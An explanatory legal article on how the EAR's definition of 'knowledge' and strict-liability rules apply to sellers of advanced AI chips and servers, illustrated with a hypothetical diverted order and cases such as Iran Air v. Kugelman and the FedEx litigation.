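# Knowledge and the duty to inquire in US export controls on AI chips and servers

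## How a sale of AI chips comes under US export law

The United States restricts foreign sales of the most powerful chips for training and running AI systems, and of the servers that contain them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules. Some apply regardless of what the seller knew about the buyer. Others apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of certain facts, such as what the buyer will do with the chips. BIS defines "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. The definition matters because AI hardware passes through many companies, and the early sellers seldom deal with the final users.

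The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, cover commercial goods, software and technology, including "dual-use" items with both civilian and military uses. Weapons mostly fall under a separate State Department regime. BIS draws its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which was passed as part of that year's defense authorization act. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) cites two of those powers. Section 1753 of the Act authorizes the agency to regulate exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. Section 1754 authorizes it to list foreign persons and end uses that threaten US security or foreign policy, and to restrict shipments to them.

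BIS imposed specific controls on advanced AI chips on October 7, 2022, and revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. It announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme, and formally withdrew it on November 19, 2026, in a rule whose main purpose was to restrict remote access to AI chips in foreign data centers.

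### When a sale needs a license

A license is BIS's permission for a transaction that the EAR would otherwise forbid. A seller needs one only if the item is "subject to the EAR". Part 734 of the regulations, BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, defines that phrase broadly. It covers everything physically in the United States, every item of US origin anywhere in the world, and many foreign-made goods, either because they contain more than a set share of controlled US content or because they are the "direct product" of certain US technology or software. But most things that are subject to the EAR can leave the country without a license, and BIS warns readers not to confuse being subject to the EAR with needing a license. A seller needs a license only where another part of the regulations requires one, which depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive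 it and what they will do with it.

The Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of sensitive items, gives each type of item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). ECCN 3A090 mainly covers chips whose total processing performance (TPP), the EAR's measure of computing power, is above set levels. ECCN 4A090 covers computers and circuit assemblies that contain such chips.

These items have needed a license since November 19, 2026 for countries in three of the EAR's country groups, D:1, D:4 and D:5, and for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). BIS added the five named countries because of the risk of diversion, meaning the movement of an item to a user, use or country other than the declared one. Country Group D:5, the list of countries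 under a US arms embargo, is the most important group for AI chips. It includes China, which for export purposes includes Hong Kong. The chip rules name Macau separately and treat it much like a D:5 country. Japan is on none of these lists.

A sale to a buyer in an unlisted country can still require a license because of where the buyer or its parent company is based. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, BIS began in 2023 to require a license for controlled chips going anywhere in the world if the recipient has its headquarters in a country of concern. The rule covers companies with a parent in China or another D:5 country, so a sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Japan requires a license even when the same sale to a Japanese-owned company there would not.

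The Entity List names foreign companies, institutions and individuals that BIS considers a threat to US security or foreign policy. A seller needs a license to supply them with the items specified in each entry, often everything subject to the EAR. In September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to companies in which listed parties own 50 percent or more. It suspended this change two months later and has since prolonged the suspension through January 10, 2027, so a listing does not currently apply automatically to the listed company's subsidiaries.

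BIS can approve an export that requires a license. The EAR sets a review policy for each kind of application, and under a "presumption of denial" an applicant can expect a refusal, which makes the license requirement close to a ban. For chips bound for China and Macau, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the Nvidia H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, on conditions that include commercial availability in the United States. A company that ships an H200 to Shanghai without applying for a license breaks the law, even if BIS would have approved the sale.

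### The route of one accelerator

The EAR distinguishes exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export sends an item out of the United States, and a reexport sends it from one foreign country to another. BIS defines an in-country transfer as a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country, so it can happen without the item moving. Intermediate stops don't change the country of export, so servers sent from the United States to Shenzhen through Tokyo are an export to China.

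The exporter is, broadly, the party in the United States with the authority to decide on and control sending the item abroad. This is usually the seller, but a foreign buyer that arranges its own shipping can agree in writing to have its US agent act as exporter. Outside the United States, the duty falls on whichever company reexports or transfers the item, whatever its nationality. Half a dozen parties can therefore be responsible in turn for a single accelerator (a chip specialized for AI calculations).

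A California company that designs an AI chip but has no factory might send its design files to a foundry in Taiwan, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. The files count as technology, so sending them makes the designer an exporter before any chip exists. The designer knows the foundry well but may not yet have a buyer for the particular chip.

The foundry then makes the chip, which has never been in the United States but is still subject to US law under the advanced computing foreign direct product rule. According to BIS, the rule covers a 3A090 chip bound for any location worldwide if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major components are such products. When the foundry hands the chip to a separate company for packaging and testing, it makes an in-country transfer if that company is also in Taiwan and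 a reexport if it is in Malaysia. Both firms know at least the name on the order, but they generally do not know who will buy the finished product. They are more likely to have doubts about the customer placing the order, which may be acting for a designer that could not order the chips openly. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) deals with this early part of the supply chain.

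The accelerator then goes to a server maker, which typically mounts eight of them in one machine with ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment. If the server maker builds the machine in California, the chip enters the United States as an import, and the finished server leaves as an export. The server maker is the exporter if it ships to a distributor abroad. If it sells to an American distributor that sends the machine overseas, the distributor is normally the exporter, and the server maker has made a domestic sale. The chip designer has usually been paid by then and need not be a party to either sale, although it may learn about large customers through technical support or when it allocates scarce chips.

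A distributor buys in its own name and resells. When the distributor and its customer are both in Japan, delivery to the customer is an in-country transfer, and the distributor is the transferor. At this point the server maker normally has only the information about the customer that the distributor chose to pass on, perhaps a company name, an installation address and a statement of intended use. It may never have spoken to anyone at the customer's company. After delivery it receives even less information, unless the customer asks for repairs or software updates.

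The customer in this sale is a data center operator, which keeps the servers and rents out time on them. The person who uses the accelerator may be in another country and never own any hardware. For years the regulations did not cover this remote use. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces that position to a BIS advisory opinion of January 2009, which concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed it in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore rent time in Japan on chips that it could not buy for delivery to Shanghai. The extent of that freedom is now disputed. Morrison Foerster describes as "contestable" several assertions in BIS's November 2026 rule about the legal status of earlier data centers that served such customers.

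BIS issued that rule to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on physical shipments. A shipper needs a license if it has knowledge that the chips will go into a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in a D:5 country or Macau. The control also applies when the use changes later. An operator that first serves Japanese customers and then switches to Chinese ones may be making an in-country transfer even if the chips stay where they are.

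The operator knows who holds and pays for each account, but it may not know whether the account holder is using the computing time itself or reselling it. The server maker is several contracts removed from the account holder and would have to ask the distributor to get this information from the operator. The distributor and the operator each have a commercial reason not to disclose their customers to a supplier.

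### Levels of fault and maximum penalties

US export law distinguishes three levels of fault. Under strict liability, a company is liable for making a prohibited shipment regardless of what it knew or intended. Where a rule requires knowledge, the company is liable only if it knew the relevant fact, though the EAR defines knowledge broadly. A criminal conviction requires willfulness, which roughly means being aware that the conduct is unlawful.

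BIS imposes civil penalties itself, through an administrative process. BIS's *Penalties* gives the maximum as $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The dollar figure dates from January 15, 2025. It would ordinarily have risen with inflation in 2026, but the government shutdown of late 2025 prevented the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing the October price index used for the adjustment. Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, therefore told agencies to keep their 2025 levels (Vought 2026, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*). Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* confirms that the freeze covers the Commerce Department's export penalties, and the eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* still gave $374,474 in August 2026.

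The fixed figure hardly matters for AI hardware. Twice the transaction value is higher once a sale exceeds $187,237, and a single server with eight current accelerators generally costs more than that. The maximum penalty for one violation on a $60 million order would be $120 million. BIS may impose a penalty for each violation, so a seller can face several penalties for one order that leaves in several unlawful shipments.

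Each criminal violation carries a maximum of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, which bars it from every transaction subject to the EAR and bars anyone else from taking part in such a transaction with it. BIS can issue a temporary denial order without first hearing the company, and the order lasts up to 180 days and is renewable. After certain criminal convictions, a denial can last ten years. Even a temporary order could do more damage than a fine to a business that depends on selling American chips.

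### An order for a customer in Japan

Suppose a distributor orders 256 servers from a server maker in the United States, on behalf of a cloud company in Japan that was founded four months ago and opened for business the same day. Each server holds eight GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI accelerator), for a total of 2,048. US export controls cover both the GPUs and the servers.

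The sale to Japan needs no license unless the customer or the use is restricted. The customer would be restricted if it were on the Entity List or had its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The use would be restricted if, for example, the company planned to rent computing power above the November 2026 threshold to businesses with headquarters or parents in those places.

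## What the regulation means by knowledge

Suppose the cloud company in Japan plans to rent its new servers to companies headquartered in Shanghai, in amounts above the November 2026 threshold. The server maker needs a license if it has "knowledge" of the plan. Nobody has told the server maker about it, but some of its staff have doubts about the customer. Whether those doubts amount to knowledge depends on two sentences in the EAR's glossary, section 772.1.

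BIS defines knowledge of a circumstance to include "positive knowledge" that it exists or is "substantially certain to occur". The definition also covers "awareness of a high probability" that the circumstance exists or will arise later. That awareness "is inferred" if there is evidence of either "conscious disregard of facts known to a person" or "willful avoidance of facts". The definition does not apply to part 760 of the EAR, which deals with foreign boycotts.

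### The elements of the definition

Positive knowledge is knowledge in the ordinary sense. The server maker has it if the distributor forwards a signed rental contract between the cloud company and a customer in Shanghai.

Substantial certainty concerns future events. Many export rules depend on what a buyer will do after delivery, and no seller can be completely sure of that. If the server maker has seen contracts that commit all of the cloud company's capacity to Shanghai customers from the day the servers arrive, it cannot argue in its defense that the deals might still have fallen through.

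The high-probability standard covers a seller that is less sure, but the seller must be aware that the probability is high. A server maker's files might contain enough scattered information to show that rentals to Shanghai were likely, without anyone at the company having put it together. On the wording alone, that company was careless but did not have knowledge.

People seldom write down that they are aware of such a thing, so BIS has to prove it from their conduct. An employee who reads in the cloud company's investor presentation that its founders set it up to serve the Chinese market, and processes the order without telling anyone, is consciously disregarding a known fact. A manager who tells the sales team not to ask who will rent the servers, because the answer might mean applying for a license, is willfully avoiding facts. Both kinds of conduct are evidence of awareness, not separate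 forms of knowledge.

The strength of that evidence depends partly on the words "is inferred". The Commerce Department used almost the same high-probability wording in a 2023 rule for companies that take federal subsidies to build chip plants, but that rule, in the eCFR's *§ 231.106 Knowingly*, says awareness "can be inferred". The EAR's "is" might mean that proof of willful avoidance conclusively establishes awareness, or it might just be looser drafting. Courts apply a related doctrine, willful blindness, which has its own conditions.

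The definition also does not address whether each employee's knowledge counts as the company's, as Export Law Blog pointed out when discussing a BIS case against a manufacturer. At the server maker, the account manager may have heard the customer mention Shanghai, the finance department may have seen a payment from Hong Kong, and a support engineer may have noticed that the installation address is an empty building. Each of them has a small doubt, and the definition has no rule for combining those doubts to decide what the company knew.

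### Where the wording came from

The high-probability test comes from criminal law. In 1962 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the Model Penal Code as a template for state criminal codes. Under section 2.02(7), a person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes it does not. The drafters had in mind people who suspect the truth and deliberately avoid confirming it.

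Congress adopted the high-probability test in 1988, when it amended the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the law against bribing foreign officials. Companies often pay such bribes through agents. Until 1988, a company broke the law if it paid an agent while "knowing or having reason to know" that the agent would pass the money on as a bribe. Congress replaced "reason to know" with this test, including the exception for a person who actually believes otherwise.

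The Industry Coalition on Technology Transfer, a group of trade associations, set out much of this history in a 2004 letter in BIS's *Record of Comments*. The coalition cited the congressional conference report to argue that mere negligence did not count as knowledge under the amended bribery law. Eric Hirschhorn, who signed the letter, later headed BIS during the Obama administration.

According to the coalition, the Commerce Department deliberately borrowed the 1988 definition in 1991 for rules that required a license for otherwise uncontrolled goods if the exporter knew they were going to a weapons program. Brent Carlson, a compliance consultant, and Michael Huneke, a lawyer, write in *How Not to Stand Out Like a Sore Thumb (Part 2)* that the definition has been in the EAR in its present form since the general rewrite of March 1996. They treat the definitions in the bribery law and the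 EAR as the same.

The EAR definition of "knowledge" is close to the one in the bribery law, but three differences matter. The EAR version adds a sentence about inferring awareness and omits the law's exception for actual belief. It also lists "reason to know", which Congress had removed from the bribery law, as a variant of "knowledge".

The missing exception could affect a seller that asks questions and accepts the answers. Suppose the server maker hears a rumor about Shanghai and asks the cloud company, which provides letters from several Japanese customers. The server maker sincerely believes the letters. Under the bribery law's test, that belief would defeat a finding of knowledge even if the warning signs had been strong. The EAR has no express exception for such a belief, so the server maker would have to argue that after seeing the letters it was no longer aware of a high probability.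 The two arguments will often lead to the same result.

### "Reason to know" as a variant of knowledge

In much of American law, "reason to know" is an objective test. A person has reason to know a fact if a reasonable person with the same information would have inferred it, even if it never occurred to him. A reader who finds the phrase in an export rule is likely to assume it means the same thing there.

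Section 772.1 of the EAR lists "reason to know" and "reason to believe" in parentheses as variants of "knowledge", so its definition of knowledge applies wherever either phrase appears. On this reading, a rule that applies when a seller has "reason to know" of a prohibited use applies only if the seller is certain of the use or aware of a high probability of it. A seller that carelessly overlooked the signs would not have "reason to know". The definition's origin supports this reading, because Congress had adopted the high-probability test to replace "reason to know".

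Sanctions law contains a real negligence test. In the Treasury Department's sanctions rules on the financing of Hizballah, *§ 566.312* (2016) defines "knowingly" to mean that a person "has actual knowledge, or should have known". Carlson and Huneke quote the same formula from the Iran Sanctions Act of 1996. Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) also considers "reason to know" when it decides whether to pursue a violation. According to the online commentary *OFAC FAQ 45*, OFAC generally finds that a company had reason to know if it failed to do the expected due diligence.

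Treasury's rule on American investment in Chinese technology companies is an even closer comparison because it uses all the same terms. Its *§ 850.216* (2024) lists actual knowledge, awareness of a high probability and "reason to know" as three alternatives. Under the enforcement provisions that accompany *§ 850.101*, an investor that fails to make "a reasonable and diligent inquiry" may be found to have had reason to know what the inquiry would have revealed. Bloomberg Law's *Outbound Investment Rule Embraces New National Security Paradigm* describes this as constructive knowledge, meaning that the law treats a person as knowing something whether or not he did. The EAR definition has no such inquiry requirement and treats "reason to know" as another name for knowledge. The comparison has limited weight because a different department wrote the investment rule almost thirty years later.

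The wording gives some support to a broader reading. BIS wrote that knowledge "includes" certainty and awareness of a high probability, while both the investment rule and the chip-subsidy rule use "means". A definition that "includes" two things may leave room for others. BIS also sometimes uses "know" and "reason to know" side by side, as if they were different. Its current guidance for exporters refers to rules with "know" or "reason to know" language, and in 2004 it drafted guidance under which a policy of avoiding bad news would be evidence of "knowledge or reason to know". Bill Root, who commented as an individual, asked BIS to delete "or reason to know" because it suggested "something broader than the definition". BIS never resolved the point. But lawyers often use two words where one would do, so the pairing is weak evidence against a definition that expressly lists the terms as synonyms.

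Carlson and Huneke also arrive at a demanding standard, but for different reasons. They describe the "high probability" test as more elastic than "should have known", and they expect BIS to use circumstantial evidence to prove awareness. Between June 2022 and December 2023, BIS and other federal agencies published joint notices listing warning signs of evasion. A company that received an order with several of those signs would struggle to convince BIS that it had noticed nothing. In Carlson and Huneke's view, such a company can proceed safely only if its due diligence establishes "actual knowledge that evasion is not, in fact, going to happen".

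That is sensible advice for a company that wants to avoid an investigation, but it goes further than the definition requires. A seller that thinks diversion is possible but unlikely is not aware of a high probability of it. The published warnings help BIS prove what a seller was thinking and make a claim of ignorance less believable, especially from a large chipmaker with a compliance department, but BIS must still prove awareness. *Looking through a Glass Onion* (Carlson and Huneke, 2025) compares the definition to a glass onion, which looks intricate but is transparent once understood. However, the meaning of "reason to know" is unsettled, so at least part of the definition still seems unclear.

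### The attempt to add a reasonable-person test

BIS once tried to write an objective test into the definition. On October 13, 2004 it published BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004), a proposed rule that would have changed the wording in four ways:

- A seller would have known a fact if a reasonable person in its situation would have concluded that the fact was more likely than not.
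- "More likely than not" would have replaced "high probability" in the test of the seller's own awareness.
- The words "inter alia" (among other things) would have made clear that BIS could infer awareness from evidence other than conscious disregard and willful avoidance.
- "Conscious disregard of facts known to a person" would have become "conscious disregard of facts".

BIS said that the new probability wording was "not a change from current policy and practice". In its experience, companies already treated a fact that was more likely than not as highly probable. It reasoned that a business person who sees signs of a problem applies for a license or gives up the sale, and one who sees none goes ahead, so the choice of phrase would rarely affect the decision. BIS added that "more likely than not" was a familiar legal standard and would reduce the need for lawyers. It defended the reasonable-person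 test mainly as a way to help the public understand the definition.

The argument about business decisions applies to cautious companies. It does not cover a company that ships even though it thinks diversion is slightly more likely than not, which is the case where the wording would decide whether the company was liable.

Most of the letters in the comment file came from exporters, their trade associations and their lawyers, who had an interest in a narrow definition. Their main objection was that BIS was lowering the threshold while denying it. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represented American chipmakers, wrote that "more likely than not" was "on the edge of flipping a coin". It described the existing standard as a small extension of actual knowledge that its members understood and could manage. David Kirby of CustomsPoint, a small company in Texas, supported most of the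 proposal but made the same objection. He took "more likely than not" to mean 51 percent or more, and "high probability" to mean perhaps 80 to 100 percent.

The Industry Coalition on Technology Transfer equated "high probability" with "clear and convincing evidence", a standard of proof that courts place well above a bare majority of the evidence. The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, an independent advocate for small companies within the government, cited bankruptcy rulings that drew the same distinction. The analogy is imperfect because a standard of proof measures how strongly the evidence must persuade a court, while the definition concerns how likely the seller thought a fact was. But the commenters were right that in ordinary English, "highly probable" means more than "more likely than not". Few people would use it to describe a fact with a 55 percent chance of being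 true.

Several commenters thought the reasonable-person test would turn the knowledge standard into a negligence standard. The American Association of Exporters and Importers argued that this would exceed the authority Congress had given BIS. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that deleting "known to a person" would make it risky for a company to ignore any public information about a customer. It expected its members to build new databases, search public sources and apply for more licenses in response. The technology coalition objected to "inter alia" because a company that had no actual knowledge, blocked no information and ignored no relevant facts could still be found to have known.

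Server makers had a more practical complaint. Sun Microsystems called knowledge an "anthropomorphic concept" that was hard to apply to a multinational company, which collects information about customers in many departments and sometimes in 90 or more countries. To behave like one reasonable person, the company would have to connect all that information and stop suspect orders in time. Sun still thought a reasonable-person test could be an improvement in some situations. An alliance of computer companies including Dell, Hewlett Packard, IBM and Intel suggested varying the standard of care with the strategic value of the goods. Sellers of items with low strategic value would only check customers against government lists, while sellers of strategically controlled goods would follow more extensive procedures. Servers with advanced AI chips would belong in the stricter category today.

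BIS also proposed expanding its list of red flags, abnormal circumstances that should make a seller suspicious, from 12 to 23. Among the new flags were a delivery address in a free trade zone and a customer that spells its name differently on different shipments. Sun pointed out that the spelling of names transliterated from Chinese or Arabic often varies. Another new flag was a customer known or suspected to have dealings with embargoed countries. The technology coalition replied that almost every significant foreign customer would raise this flag, because only the United States maintained the embargoes and companies from other countries could lawfully trade with the targets.

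Under the proposed guidance, a manufacturer selling specially ordered equipment in an industry it knew well might have to investigate more thoroughly than a distributor of off-the-shelf goods. BIS also planned to delete a sentence stating that the guidance "does not change or interpret the EAR". The Semiconductor Industry Association wanted to keep the sentence so that companies could tell advice from legal duties.

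### The proposed safe harbor

In return for the wider definition, BIS offered sellers a safe harbor, a procedure that would protect them from liability if they followed it. A seller would first comply with the ordinary license requirements, check the parties against government lists, and identify and resolve any red flags. It would then send BIS a written report before making the sale. BIS expected to answer most reports within 45 days. It could agree that the seller had dealt with the concerns, disagree and ask for more information, inform the seller that it needed a license, or take more time.

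If the date in BIS's acknowledgment passed without an answer, the seller could not treat the silence as approval. It had to call BIS, and could proceed under the safe harbor only if BIS told it that no reply was coming. While it waited, it could not apply for a license for the same transaction. The server maker in the example might have had to hold 256 machines for a month and a half and then start a license application.

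The protection also covered only knowledge that BIS would otherwise have attributed to the seller under the reasonable-person test. A seller that was actually aware that diversion was more likely than not could not use it, even if BIS had accepted its report. The Semiconductor Industry Association therefore saw no protection against the change that worried it most, the move away from "high probability". The technology coalition compared the scheme to a bank that lends only to people who can prove they don't need the money. Both organizations expected companies to apply for a license instead.

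### The withdrawal and what it proves

BIS extended the comment period by a month, to December 15, 2004, and received 18 comments, nine of them from associations. It withdrew the whole proposal on October 18, 2006. BIS reported in its withdrawal notice, *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2006), that the most common objection to the new definition was that it made substantive changes. Commenters also complained that BIS had not explained why any change was necessary. After considering several modifications, BIS concluded that the proposal would neither clarify the public's responsibilities nor make the regulations more effective.

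The definition therefore kept "high probability" and "known to a person", and it still has no reasonable-person test. A seller's lawyer has a fairly good argument that "reason to know" should not be read as an objective standard, because BIS proposed such a standard and gave it up.

The withdrawal is weaker evidence about how high a "high probability" must be. BIS summarized the commenters' view without accepting it. In the notice, BIS did not say that the existing standard requires more than "more likely than not", nor did it retract its 2004 claim that the two phrases meant the same in practice. BIS could still take that position in a penalty case, but it would have to defend it against the ordinary meaning of the words, and the preamble to a rule that never took effect would offer little support.

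### Four sellers under three tests

Suppose four sellers each ship identical servers to the company in Japan, which secretly sends them on to Shanghai. Before shipping, the first three put the chance of diversion at 30, 55 and 85 percent, and a reasonable seller with the same information would have made the same estimates. The fourth never considered diversion, although a reasonable seller in its position would have concluded that it was more likely than not.

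| Seller's view before shipping | Current EAR definition | 2004 proposal | "Should have known" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | Does not know | Does not know | Depends on what reasonable checks would have revealed |
| 55 percent | Disputed, but probably does not know | Knows | Probably knows |
| 85 percent | Probably knows | Knows | Almost certainly knows |
| Never considered it | Does not know, unless it disregarded or avoided facts | Knows | Probably knows |

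Under the 2004 proposal, the seller that put the probability at 30 percent would have counted as knowing if a reasonable person with the same information would have put it at 60 percent, whatever the seller itself believed. The current definition depends on the seller's own awareness, although an implausibly low estimate might lead BIS to suspect that the seller had disregarded something.

It is uncertain whether the sellers at 55 and 85 percent have knowledge, because neither the EAR nor BIS's 2004 and 2006 notices attach a percentage to "high probability". Kirby's range of 80 to 100 percent was one commenter's interpretation of the phrase. The seller at 85 percent falls within that range and would struggle to argue that the probability was not high. The seller at 55 percent would have knowledge only if BIS's 2004 account of its own practice is a correct reading of the regulation.

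The choice of test matters most for the fourth seller. Under the current definition, it can be careless and still lack knowledge. But it would have to persuade BIS that the possibility never occurred to it, and a single internal email expressing doubt about the customer could defeat that defense.

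## Which prohibitions depend on knowledge and which do not

A seller that never considered diversion may well lack "knowledge" as the EAR define it, but that is a defense only where the rule requires knowledge. The basic rule against shipping a controlled chip without a license applies whether or not the seller had knowledge.

### Shipping without a required license

In BIS's *Part 764*, the enforcement part of the EAR, section 764.2(a) forbids any transaction that the regulations prohibit and does not mention the company's state of mind. Most of the prohibitions it enforces are among the ten "general prohibitions" in BIS's *Part 736*. General Prohibition One applies if an item's classification means that it needs a license for the destination country, and General Prohibition Three covers foreign-made chips that fall under a direct product rule. Neither mentions knowledge. A reseller that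 sends controlled servers to Shanghai without a license is therefore liable for a civil penalty even if it misread the chip's specifications or thought its supplier had obtained the license.

BIS still has to prove what the company shipped and where. The destination can be hard to determine when a buyer in Japan always planned to send the servers to Shanghai. Part 736 refers to "the country of ultimate destination", so BIS could argue that the server maker exported to China without a license, whatever it believed about the destination. The server maker would reply that its export to Japan was lawful and that the buyer's reexport was a separate violation. That reply would probably succeed if the buyer had installed the servers in Japan first, but it would be weaker if a freight forwarder in Tokyo had only relabeled the crates.

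For the most powerful chips, the license requirement for buyers with a Chinese parent company has moved from a rule that depends on the seller's knowledge to one that does not. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the requirement began in November 2023 in section 744.23, which applies only to a seller with knowledge. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved it, for those chips, to section 742.6, where controls are based on the chip and its destination. When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule that May, companies were unsure whether the requirement had survived. BIS has since confirmed that it had, and that it applied in every destination outside the United States, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

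A seller that checked a Japanese customer carefully and still missed its parent in Shanghai would have had a defense under section 744.23, but not under General Prohibition One. The November 2026 rule rewrote the destination controls again, restoring what Morrison Foerster calls the "prior license requirements" for the three country groups. Whether a seller has the defense therefore depends on which section applied on the day of shipment.

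### *Iran Air v. Kugelman*

The leading ruling on strict liability is *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), from the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote the court's opinion, and Judge Laurence Silberman wrote a concurrence.

In August 1985 Iran Air ordered three signal generators, devices used to test aircraft communications equipment, from Fluke Germany. The airline asked for delivery to its address at Frankfurt airport "for reforwarding to Tehran Iran". Neither Fluke Germany nor its Dutch affiliate had any in stock, so the affiliate got them from the American manufacturer, Fluke USA. The invoices between the Fluke companies carried a warning that the license covered Germany only, but the invoice to Iran Air did not. The airline shipped the generators to Iran a few days after receiving them, without the reexport license that US rules required.

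Five years later the Commerce Department charged Iran Air with causing an unlicensed reexport. An administrative law judge dismissed the charge because the department had neither alleged nor proved knowledge. The department's acting under secretary for exports ruled that the department did not have to allege or prove knowledge, and sent the case back. The judge twice refused to change the result. The under secretary then imposed the maximum fine of $100,000 and suspended the airline's export privileges for 24 months, 21 of which would be waived if it paid the fine promptly.

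The Export Administration Act of 1979, then in force, provided criminal penalties for "knowing" violations, heavier ones for "willful" violations, and civil penalties with no stated mental element. Iran Air argued that the knowledge requirement in the first provision governed all three, because Congress had headed it "In general". Ginsburg found the text and history inconclusive. Courts at that time followed the *Chevron* doctrine and deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, and she held that the department's reading was reasonable. Congress had left the department free to define violations and had told it to consider a violator's culpability when setting civil penalties. The department had also deleted "knowingly" from the regulation in 1980, so the airline had fair notice.

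Iran Air still won on the penalty, which the court sent back for a reasoned decision. The administrative law judge had regarded the violations as inadvertent slips that deserved a warning at most, and the under secretary had not explained why he chose the maximum. Ginsburg also noted the five-year delay, the lack of any special danger to national security, and the department's apparent failure to charge any Fluke company.

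The ruling does not establish what Iran Air failed to know, because the administrative law judge never specified whether the airline was unaware that the generators were American or that they needed a license. Less advanced Fluke models apparently did not need one. Silberman pointed out that strict liability rested on the regulation. The government had conceded that without it, the department could not have penalized an unknowing violator. The Supreme Court abandoned *Chevron* deference in 2024 but left in place earlier rulings that had relied on it. Congress had already replaced the 1979 Act with the 2018 one.

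The regulation in the case also treated exporters and reexporters differently. It barred anyone from reexporting the goods without permission, and it barred companies from exporting them from the United States "with the knowledge" that someone would reexport them. The first prohibition applied to Iran Air and the second to Fluke USA, so only Fluke USA could have used ignorance as a defense.

### Causing or aiding someone else's violation

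The department charged Iran Air under what is now section 764.2(b), which provides that no person may "cause or aid, abet, counsel, command, induce, procure, permit, or approve" a violation. Its text does not require knowledge. *Iran Air* settled for the D.C. Circuit that "causing" a violation is a strict-liability offense. FedEx later disputed whether the same is true of aiding and abetting.

FedEx had twice paid to settle charges under this section. The first settlement, for $370,000, covered six alleged violations involving Syria, the United Arab Emirates and China. In 2017 BIS alleged 53 more violations, over aircraft parts and equipment that FedEx had carried to two organizations on the Entity List, and FedEx paid $500,000. Its screening software flagged a recipient only if the name exactly matched the full name on the list, even when the address was nearly identical. BIS alleged that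 FedEx "knew or should have known" about this weakness, although BIS read the section as not requiring proof of knowledge.

FedEx then sued and lost. Judge Millett (2022), in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce*, relied mainly on the wording of the 2018 Act. Congress had required willfulness for crimes, intent for evasion and knowledge for dealing in items connected with a violation, but no mental state for civil aiding and abetting. FedEx argued that aiding and abetting has always required knowledge in the law of civil wrongs. Millett replied that some state courts require actual knowledge, while others accept a general awareness of wrongdoing or even recklessness.

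The decision is a limited endorsement of BIS's reading. Congress exempted BIS's export control functions from ordinary judicial review, so FedEx could win only by showing that BIS had plainly defied a clear command in the statute. Millett called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass". The court held that BIS may read the section as imposing strict liability, but did not have to decide whether that is the best reading.

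It also did not decide how much help counts as aiding. FedEx physically carried the goods. A chip designer contributes much less directly if it sells GPUs to a server maker in California and a stranger smuggles the finished servers to China a year later. If that sale were aiding, strict liability would extend to every supplier in the chain, and the knowledge requirement that Congress wrote for sales connected with a violation would protect very few of them. This is a good argument for reading "aid" narrowly, but BIS has not written such a limit into the section.

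In practice, culpability affects the penalty. Under BIS's penalty guidelines, which Millett quotes, a case of simple negligence with no aggravating factors may end in a warning letter or no action. A carrier that moved one crate of servers in good faith is technically liable but may pay no penalty.

Attempted violations differ from completed ones. In *Dart v. United States*, a 1988 case that Ginsburg discusses, officials had seized high-technology equipment at Los Angeles airport before it left for Czechoslovakia. Both sides accepted that an attempted violation requires knowledge or intent. An exporter may thus have a better defense if the authorities stop its shipment than if the shipment gets through.

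### General Prohibition Ten

General Prohibition Ten, section 736.2(b)(10), is the most important rule for a company that exports nothing itself. A person may not deal with an item subject to the EAR while knowing that someone has broken the export rules in connection with it, is about to break them or intends to. This covers almost anything a business can do with the item, including selling, buying, financing, storing, using, transporting and servicing it. No license exception overrides the prohibition. Section 764.2(e) repeats it in the list of violations and adds negotiating to facilitate such dealings.

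General Prohibition Ten applies only if the person knows of the violation when it acts. If a server maker agrees to deliver 256 servers in four equal shipments and learns after the second that the buyer is sending them to Shanghai, it has not violated the prohibition by making the first two shipments, but it would by making the third. The definition of knowledge applies here too, so being aware of a high probability of a violation is enough.

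General Prohibition Ten requires knowledge of a "violation", but the wording does not settle whether a person must know about the license requirement. Someone who knows that servers are going to Shanghai but has never heard of the requirement arguably does not know of a violation. A chipmaker with an export compliance department could not credibly make that argument.

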